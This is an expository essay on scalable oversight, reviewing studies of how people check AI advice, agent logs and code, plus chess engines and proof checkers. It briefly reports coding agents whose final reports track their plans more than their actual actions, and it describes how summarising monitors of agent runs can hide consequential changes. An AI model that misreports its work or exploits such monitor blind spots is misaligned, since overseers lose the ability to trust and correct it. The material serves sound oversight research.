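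Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested language model advice at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading comments from the model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

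Here the advice itself was unreliable. On tests and prescriptions, the model's suggestions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice as toward it. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The academic reviewers missed this because a note can be thorough and consistent and still omit a symptom nobody asked about. A company that grades its code reviewers on their written reasons could make the same mistake.

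### Radiologists who had a better reader beside them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why good advice may fail to help. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked in turn with the X-ray alone, the X-ray and an AI's estimates, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and all three. Accuracy here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

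The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's estimates could also have helped, because a formula that combined them with the radiologists' own would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

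The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would not get worse, on average, from receiving more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's estimates with their own readings badly. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its estimate as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. A shadow on the image can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

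The best arrangement the researchers found sent most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. They also calculate that showing radiologists the estimate would be worthwhile far more often if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training might change which arrangement is best.

### Fact-checkers and the division of labor

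People who see an AI's answer may do worse than the AI because they discount its answer, or because they stop trying and contribute less themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these explanations in a fact-checking experiment, which they extended in a 2026 revision. About 1,500 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and for each statement they saw a probability that it was true, based on answers from GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

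The method depends on the curve V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after being shown the probability x. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so a person adds something only where V(x) is higher than that. People added most when the AI was least certain, at x = 50%, where they were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following the AI.

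The policy follows directly. The AI should decide the statements it is confident about, and people should decide the rest. A second experiment tested this with new participants:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI where confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI where confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 74.9% |

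Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced better results than either achieved alone, and cut the human time per statement by more than half. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements left to them added almost nothing, because the AI was uncertain about those statements and its estimates carried little information.

To find out why people had done worse than the AI on the statements it was confident about, the researchers needed to know what each person would have thought without its help. They used the condition in which people didn't see the AI's estimate to work out how reliable a person's own information was at each level of effort, measured by time spent, clicks on a search link, and whether people said they had used outside sources. From the effort people made when they did see the estimate, the researchers inferred how reliable those people's own information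 was. They then compared people's final answers with the best answers possible using both that information and the AI's estimate.

People put in roughly a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimate. This lowered their chance of being right on their own information by only 0.1 points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements the AI confidently judged false. Combining the evidence badly lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. Separating these two effects assumes that the three measures capture all the effort that matters, so someone who looked at the screen for a minute without thinking would count as having tried.

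The same analysis suggests which part of the combining went wrong. The final judgment can be written as a weighted sum on the scale of log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

final judgment = b × AI's evidence + c × own evidence

If the AI's evidence and the person's own are independent, each should get a weight of about 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, so they were close to right about the AI but far too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. An earlier analysis found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87, so they judged their own evidence about right but discounted the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge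 their own abilities. If so, a professional code reviewer needs evidence about the AI's record, while an amateur needs evidence about her own.

The fact-checkers had also completed five practice rounds and then seen the correct answer after every statement, but they remained overconfident. Feedback may take more than one session to work, or people may need to see their overall record.

People have less to contribute when the AI is more accurate. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and used their curve to predict the results. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of labor would still give people 14% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people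 would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. At this level of accuracy, flaws in the answer key also matter. In a sample of 20 statements on which Sol and the key disagreed, the researchers found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The policy also requires an AI whose confidence can be trusted. The researchers could check GPT-4o's confidence against about 42,000 statements with known answers, but the billing company has no comparable record for a new agent's changes to its refund code. If the agent is confidently wrong about store credit, a rule based on its confidence will keep the reviewer from seeing that change.

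### What a team's score leaves out

Most of these studies measure the team's final performance, which does not show what the human lacked. A physician who scores 76% with GPT-4 may have run out of time, left an important symptom out of her question, or read the right diagnosis and rejected it.

A few of the studies also changed the information that people or the AI had. The radiologists improved when they received the clinical history, so part of what they had lacked was information. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues gave the language model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, to see whether poor information had caused its poor advice. The advice improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Most of that gap must have had other causes, and the trial did not test whether more time, better reference material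 or more training would have reduced it.

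## Adding time, reviewers and memory

The most direct way to learn whether an overseer lacks a resource is to supply it and change nothing else. The billing company could lift its reviewer's one-hour limit. It could ask several people to review each change without seeing one another's verdicts. It could also give the reviewer notes, a summary and an index to the forty files.

### Lifting the time limit

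A reading test gives a clear example of how much extra time can help. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected the questions about long stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues later used for sandwiching. To find out which questions were hard, they had readers study a question and its four possible answers, then gave them 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to choose. These readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Readers from the same pool with no time limit were right 91.2% of the time, so unlimited time closed 83% of the gap between the timed readers' score and a perfect one.

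Pang and colleagues designed QuALITY in a way that favors readers with more time. They paid writers a bonus for questions that most hurried readers missed and most unhurried readers got right. They dropped questions that most readers found ambiguous, and their answer key was the majority answer among the unhurried readers and the question's writer. A question that divides careful people, like the one about store credit, would probably have been dropped. The gap in QuALITY is therefore mostly a matter of time and access to the text, which is also why researchers have used it for debates in which the judge cannot see the passage.

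The two groups also differed in how many passages they read. Hurried readers answered ten questions about ten different passages in 11 or 12 minutes, while unhurried readers answered twenty questions about a single passage in 50 to 60 minutes. The unhurried readers used no more than three minutes per question because one reading of the passage served for all twenty. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment had five minutes per question, which was too little to read the story, and working alone they scored about the same as the hurried readers. The people and questions were different, but the comparison suggests that extra time may do little until reviewers have enough to read the material. If so, the billing company might gain more by giving one reviewer several changes to the same part of the program than by lengthening every review.

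Practice can also make up for some of the lost time. The hurried readers scored 39.5% in the first round and 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues suggest that they had probably found better ways to search. A test that used only beginners would have overstated how much an experienced reader gains from a longer time limit.

### When work grows faster than review

In most companies, the time limit comes from the volume of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered a doubling of output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The paper's main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data are not enough to determine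 how much of it was due to AI.

The number of requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but the number she approved without a comment roughly doubled.

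The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few faults, or the automated reviewers caught as many. Or the faults may not have surfaced yet, since reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company could narrow down the explanations by having senior engineers review a random sample of the silent approvals from scratch.

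Evidence from open-source AI projects suggests that the pattern extends beyond one company, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organizations. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a rate that has held steady since early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but this difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Human review fell most among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to less than 30% later. Some firms have made skipping human review a policy. Newman and colleagues mention StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

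### Answers that are quicker to check than to find

Courts face a similar shortage of time. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff as many as 30,000 such requests in debt cases each year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

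They then built an assistant that looks for the evidence on each requirement, quotes it with a link to the page, and recommends a verdict. Sixty-six law students took part in the test. After training, they reviewed cases with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes each. The results come from 204 case reviews in each condition:

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant | Time saved |
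|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |

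On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements in the table, which all involve searching many pages for a fact. The chain of ownership takes more reasoning, and the gain there could be due to chance. Students with the assistant did at least as well as they would have by copying its answers. They scored about a point higher than the assistant alone, though that difference could also be due to chance.

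Students still relied too much on the assistant in some cases. They caught most of its mistakes, but on a few cases per requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone had tended to get the answer right. Accuracy hardly changed on whether the sum matched the complaint, but students with the assistant made different kinds of mistakes. They caught 17 of the 18 faulty requests, compared with 11 for students alone, but also rejected about five more sound requests, which canceled most of the gain.

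The assistant supplied both quotations and verdicts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A third group that saw only the quotations would have helped. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier study of 206 law students that comes close to this comparison: AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

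Time and a checklist may have mattered as much as the AI. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 requests with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of the requests in a sample of 92, although six had defects that serious. The students had more than twice as much time per case as the court's attorneys, and an explicit list of requirements to work through.

Worledge and colleagues advise designers to look for tasks in which a person can check an answer faster than produce it. The student can confirm a payment date in seconds if the AI gives a quotation and a page number. If the AI answers that nothing in the file proves the date, checking takes much longer because she has to search the file herself. So the advice may apply to only some of the AI's answers, even within one task.

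### Adding reviewers

Suppose three reviewers are each right about 70% of changes, and the company follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right, plus the chance that exactly two are, comes to

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, and with five such reviewers it would be right 84%. Voting helps because when one reviewer skips a line by accident, the others are unlikely to skip the same line. It lowers accuracy when reviewers are usually wrong. Three who are each right 40% of the time would vote correctly only 35% of the time.

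A vote cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason. Suppose no reviewer knows that the yen has no smaller unit, and this and other shared blind spots make them all wrong on the same 20 changes out of 100. If each is right on 87.5% of the other 80, each scores 70% overall. Three of them voting would score about 77%, only slightly below the 78% they would score if their mistakes were independent. But no number of reviewers could score above 80%, whereas with independent mistakes a large enough group would approach 100%.

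QuALITY shows how hard it can be to tell whether reviewers share errors. A vote of three new readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of questions. If each reader had been right 91.2% of the time and their errors were independent, the vote should have reached 97.8%, so the lower result suggests shared errors. But 91.2% is probably too high for new readers, because it comes from people whose own answers had helped to set the key. At 85% accuracy, independent errors would give 93.9%, close to the actual result. The new readers' individual scores would show whether they shared errors.

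A majority is also not the only way to combine verdicts. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones:

| Rule for blocking a change | Faulty changes blocked | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three objects | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two object | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Someone has to decide how many delayed changes it is worth accepting to stop one faulty refund, and adding reviewers does not answer that.

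The figures also assume that the reviewers are looking for the same thing. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reviewed 1,373 steps from 50 failed agent runs and marked the wrong ones. Their agreement was 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted a step as wrong only if all three had marked it and given evidence. This kept out vague complaints, but it also discarded any real error that only one or two annotators had noticed.

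### Summaries and what they leave out

A reviewer who cannot remember all of a long record needs something shorter to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their software cut each book into short passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of about a dozen summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who rated a summary during training compared it only with the passage or summaries it was based on, so they could judge it without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data from people who had read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

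To test the finished system, people did read whole books. They gave slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries a six out of seven, but on average rated its summaries well below human ones. Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it cut into pieces, but a human overseer with an hour to review forty files still needs the summaries.

The method can introduce mistakes that an overseer might miss. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person rating the next summary, which was built from this one, could have found it faithful because the mistake was already in the text she was comparing it with.

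A summary can also mislead without containing any mistakes. A clue in a detective story looks trivial until the end, and a growing resentment may show only in details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Whoever or whatever writes the summary must decide what will matter before knowing how the story ends, and an overseer who reads only the summary relies on that judgment.

Coding agents make such decisions whenever they report on their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, measured by types of action. Most of these omissions are surely harmless, since nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. But reports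 were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reviewer cannot treat a thin report as a warning sign. And the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done.

Tools that summarize an agent's record from outside also have to leave out some details. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for detecting misbehavior by agents, has a language model reduce each action to two lines of about ten words. The model is instructed to use generic phrases, such as "replace a function argument", and to omit the content of successful output. This makes similar actions easy to compare across different programs. But a billing reviewer would see the same line whether the agent had changed the size of a heading or the percentage of a refund.

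An index avoids part of the problem because the overseer can still consult the original. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that lays out an agent's run on a timeline and links every label to the part of the record it describes. They tried it on a research project in which an AI agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments). The timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, a pattern that someone reading page by page could easily miss.

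Transect's users still have to choose the categories, and language models apply them. The tool classifies a helper agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. It can report how much several labeling models agree, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement does not make a label correct. They leave the final judgment to the reviewer.

People find information faster in a well-organized record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered ten questions about agent runs with 95% accuracy and took 44 seconds per question when they used a visual display, compared with 76% and 100 seconds when they used ordinary logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a rise from 80% to 93% among eight participants.

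An overseer's judgment of whether an agent's answer is right may improve less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the standard display, but their verdicts were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it. The cart held two, and a clearer log would still have contained the false entry.

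Even when the record contains the evidence, someone has to notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed agent runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. People might do better. The billing company can check by planting two sets of faults in its test changes, one visible in the summary and the other only in the full files. If the reviewer misses only the faults that the summary omits, she needs a better summary or more time with the files. If she also misses faults that the summary mentions, more memory will not help her.

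## Adding search, calculation and proof checking

More time and better notes help an overseer use the material she already has, while searching sources or running calculations gives her new material.

### Looking things up

Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 as a test that people should not be able to solve with a search engine. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions that the experts later recognized as flawed.

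These figures include no score for outsiders without the web, so chance has to stand in for it:

share of the expert gap closed = (34 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 9/40 = 22.5%

With 74% as the reference, the share is 18%. Even these figures may overstate how much the web helps, because skilled people could probably beat chance without it by ruling out some of the options.

The result applies to questions that experts designed to defeat search, just as QuALITY sought questions that reward extra reading time. The figures of 83% of the gap closed by time and 22% by search therefore should not be generalized to typical gaps. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, is even less suitable for measuring the human gap because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders answered incorrectly.

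Still, something other than access to facts held these people back. An outsider may find a page about a chemical reaction without realizing that the reaction matters, or may be unable to follow the reasoning that connects it to the question. What they lacked counts as judgment here because the tool did not supply it, although a chemist would call most of it knowledge.

### Reading the sources or an explanation of them

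An overseer can also have an AI read the sources and explain what they imply. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this with having people read the sources themselves. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs.

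People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so both groups would have done better to copy them. The results also depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
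|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people relied too much on its explanation, which lowered their accuracy from 49% to 35%. Showing them the paragraphs as well did not solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim and, when ChatGPT was wrong, scored 11 points lower than people who had only the paragraphs.

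An overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors, so the last column matters most to her. ChatGPT was wrong on about 22 claims in 100. People with the paragraphs got about 12 of these right, and people with the explanation about 8. Always choosing correctly between the person's answer and ChatGPT's would therefore give 90% accuracy with the paragraphs and 86% with the explanation. But random guessing would have got about 11 of the 22 right, so the paragraphs kept people from being misled without helping them much to find the truth.

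One reason is that the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence for nearly a fifth of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 68% of those claims and 80% of the others. People also did worse when evidence was missing, so a failed search can mislead both an AI and its overseer.

When people answered correctly despite a wrong explanation, about 41% of the time it was because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less. They are wrong less often, but their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

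The law students who reviewed default judgments did better with a mixture of quotations and verdicts, perhaps because each quotation was about one narrow requirement. By contrast, someone who reads ten paragraphs about a tricky claim has to work out which sentences matter.

### How much chess skill depends on calculation

Chess is the best-studied case of working through possibilities. Strong players recognize familiar patterns and also look ahead by imagining moves and replies. Cutting their thinking time mainly reduces how far they can look ahead, so how well they still play gives a rough idea of how much of their skill comes from recognition.

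Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, when he played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had far less time per move than in a tournament, but his performance was only slightly below his usual rating. The drop was about 100 points. The rating system converts a difference of d points into an expected score:

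expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At a rating difference of 100 points, Kasparov with normal time would be expected to score 64% against the hurried Kasparov. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that Kasparov would have called a 100-point drop slight. It would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth at the time, and to around sixtieth by 2007.

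Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared mistakes in games between the same grandmasters at about three minutes per move and at less than thirty seconds. A chess program flagged each *blunder*, generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. The blunder rate rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in the slow games to 6.85 in the fast ones, and Chabris and Hearst concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated the importance of looking ahead.

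In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had lost more than five sixths of their time but made only 36.5% more blunders. He also objected that grandmasters lose more games through small errors that add up than through blunders, and that nobody had counted weaker players' blunders for comparison. Without that count, 1.8 extra blunders per 1,000 moves could mean a small loss of skill or a large one.

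The blunder count also depends on the program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, rechecked the fast games with a newer program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They found 5.84 in fast games from 2002 to 2007 and suggest that players had adapted to the shorter time limits that became standard after 2000, much as the hurried readers in the QuALITY experiment improved with practice.

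Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined blitz chess, in which players have less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings, a correlation of 0.9, so the better players are still better when everyone hurries. The correlation does not show how good the hurried moves were, because it would be just as high if everyone's play got worse by the same amount.

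Burns also found that haste narrows the differences between players, but less so among stronger ones, which suggests that experts depend more on recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues found that ratings predicted the winner less well as time got shorter, both in online games and in world championship matches. They concluded instead that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. That dispute remains open, but all these studies are compatible with the idea that experts play worse when they cannot calculate but still play very well.

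An amateur therefore can't catch up by thinking longer. According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot concluded that Max Euwe, a world chess champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. If the senior engineer recognizes a dangerous pattern in the refund code at a glance, the billing reviewer may not see it even with an extra afternoon.

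A chess program can calculate its way through vastly more positions than a person can. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, a world champion in *correspondence chess*, where players have days for each move, reports that he ran his old games through modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. An amateur with the same software could have found those errors without understanding why the moves were bad.

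Much of what looked like judgment in chess was therefore a substitute for calculation that people could not do. Programs have solved every position with up to seven pieces, so those positions no longer require judgment. This was possible because the rules of chess define winning, whereas the billing company has no such rule for deciding whether store credit is a fair refund.

### Whether a person still adds anything to an engine

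For some years, people using chess engines outperformed engines alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that were open to people, programs and teams of both. The teams consistently took first place, even though the programs were already stronger than any human.

Edwards gives an example of what a person could add. In one of his games, the engines of the time favored a line that left him a pawn ahead, but the endgame was a certain draw because his opponent could set up a blockade. Edwards prepared a different move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

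Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study how such teams might choose their moves. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Against a third program, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone scored 35%, counting a draw as half a win.

With a chess engine as manager, the team scored 48%. When that engine calculated much further ahead, the team's score rose only to about 50%, although the engine would have scored 94% choosing its own moves. A manager that had not been taught chess, and had learned only in which positions each partner's moves led to better results, scored 54%. In this setting, knowing when to trust each partner helped the team more than chess expertise did.

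That advantage disappeared when one partner became much stronger than the other. In the most unequal teams, neither manager improved on Leela alone. An idealized manager that could play out the rest of the game in advance still improved on Leela, so the weaker partner must sometimes have had the better move. But this manager knew exactly how the opponent would reply, and no real overseer knows that.

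Correspondence chess players may now use engines freely, and they almost never beat each other. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports on the world championship final that Edwards won with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an apparent clerical error and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding games like these, only one of the remaining 120 was decisive. In the final that began in December 2024, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

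The draws do not prove that the players contribute nothing, since two perfect players would probably also draw. Still, if human ideas regularly improved on the engine's moves, some players should be winning. A better test would be to enter unsupervised engines and see whether they score worse.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain that a person can even do harm when working with a much stronger chess engine, because she has few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. They cite evidence that once players had strong engines, ordinary chess skill mattered less and skill at choosing and configuring the engines mattered more. The person's contribution may therefore shift from picking moves to setting up the system that picks them.

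### What a proof checker guarantees

An engine's evaluation is strong evidence about a move, but usually not a guarantee. A *proof checker* is a program that can guarantee a claim is true, provided someone can state the claim exactly. People or AIs first write the claim and define every term in it in a formal language, then write a proof in the same language. The checker tests whether each step follows from the definitions, basic axioms or earlier steps by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

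If the checker accepts the proof, the claim follows from the axioms and definitions, regardless of the proof's length or its author's honesty or skill. The overseer can rely on the result without understanding the proof, as long as she trusts the part of the checker that tests the steps and makes sure that the author has not added a convenient axiom. Designers keep that part of the checker small to make it easier to trust.

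She does have to understand the claim. Suppose the billing company wants a proof that its program never refunds more than a customer paid, and an AI formalizes this as "the amount paid minus the amount refunded is never less than zero". In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 100 − 120 equals 0. If the amounts are natural numbers, the claim is true of every program, including one that refunds $120 on a $100 order. The checker would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't rule out excess refunds. The formal claim should have been that the amount refunded is never greater than the amount paid.

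The same division of work applies in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds, or "blow up". Suppose an AI submits a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. In the usual notation, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. The checker settles whether the blowup follows from the formal definitions. A mathematician still has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe the intended problem.

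The theorem would be easy if the force did not have to be smooth. Anyone could write down a flow that blows up and satisfies the second equation, choose any pressure, and define f as whatever makes the first equation balance. The force would then become infinite along with the flow, and we would learn nothing about fluids from the result. A checker would accept this proof, just as it would accept one that kept the force smooth.

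Someone also has to decide whether a flow with an outside force answers the question. The official prize problem allows a smooth force in the versions that ask for a blowup, so the theorem would answer it if it also met the problem's other conditions. But a mathematician might instead want to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. A proof checker cannot determine which question someone meant to ask.

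A proof about a program also depends on a description of the program's surroundings. The company could prove that the refund code never overpays if each request arrives once, and still lose money when the payment network sends a request twice.

### When checking is easier than doing

Proof checking is the clearest support for Leike's view that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Finding a proof may take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can check it. The same is sometimes true of ordinary work. Finding a sequence of refunds that overpays a customer may require trying millions of combinations, but once someone has found one, a reviewer can run it and see the result in seconds.

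The opposite claim, that no sequence overpays, is much harder to check. No single example can establish it, so without a proof the reviewer would have to repeat the whole search. Similarly, a chess player can quickly confirm a forced checkmate in two moves, but she can't confirm that a quiet move is the best available without considering the alternatives and the replies to each, which is much the same work as choosing the move. Checking is easier when the answer comes with evidence that takes less time to examine than the original problem takes to solve.

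In GPQA, the right answer was always one of the four options, so the outsiders only had to recognize it, but they usually failed even after half an hour with web access. An expert's explanation might have helped them, but the crowdworkers' results with ChatGPT show that an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

A deeper objection is that an overseer may not know what to check. Search tools return results for what she looks up, and a proof checker tests the claim someone gives it. If the billing reviewer doesn't know that currencies differ in their smallest units, she won't look up the yen or ask for a proof that the code rounds it correctly, so the fault would get through even if the tools worked perfectly.

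The company can measure how much this matters by giving all its reviewers the same tools and giving half of them a senior engineer's list of things to check. If the reviewers with the list catch most of the faults that the others miss, they can judge the answers, and their main difficulty was not knowing what to check. If they still approve bad changes, the main difficulty is something else.

An AI could also write the list, though in the 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the research questions GPT-4 suggested to freelancers did not improve their accuracy. A current model may do better. But if the same AI writes the refund code, chooses what to prove about it and supplies the proof, a misunderstanding of what the company wants could affect all three. The proof would still pass the checker, so someone who knows what the company wants still has to read the claim being proved.

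## Adding critiques and debates between AIs

An overseer who does not know what to check could ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the first one's work. If the second AI reports that the refund code rounds yen to two decimal places, the billing reviewer only has to decide whether the report is right, without having to think of currencies herself. An AI used this way is called a *critic*. In a debate, the first AI can also answer the criticism. Researchers hope that both methods will focus a small amount of human judgment on the deciding point.

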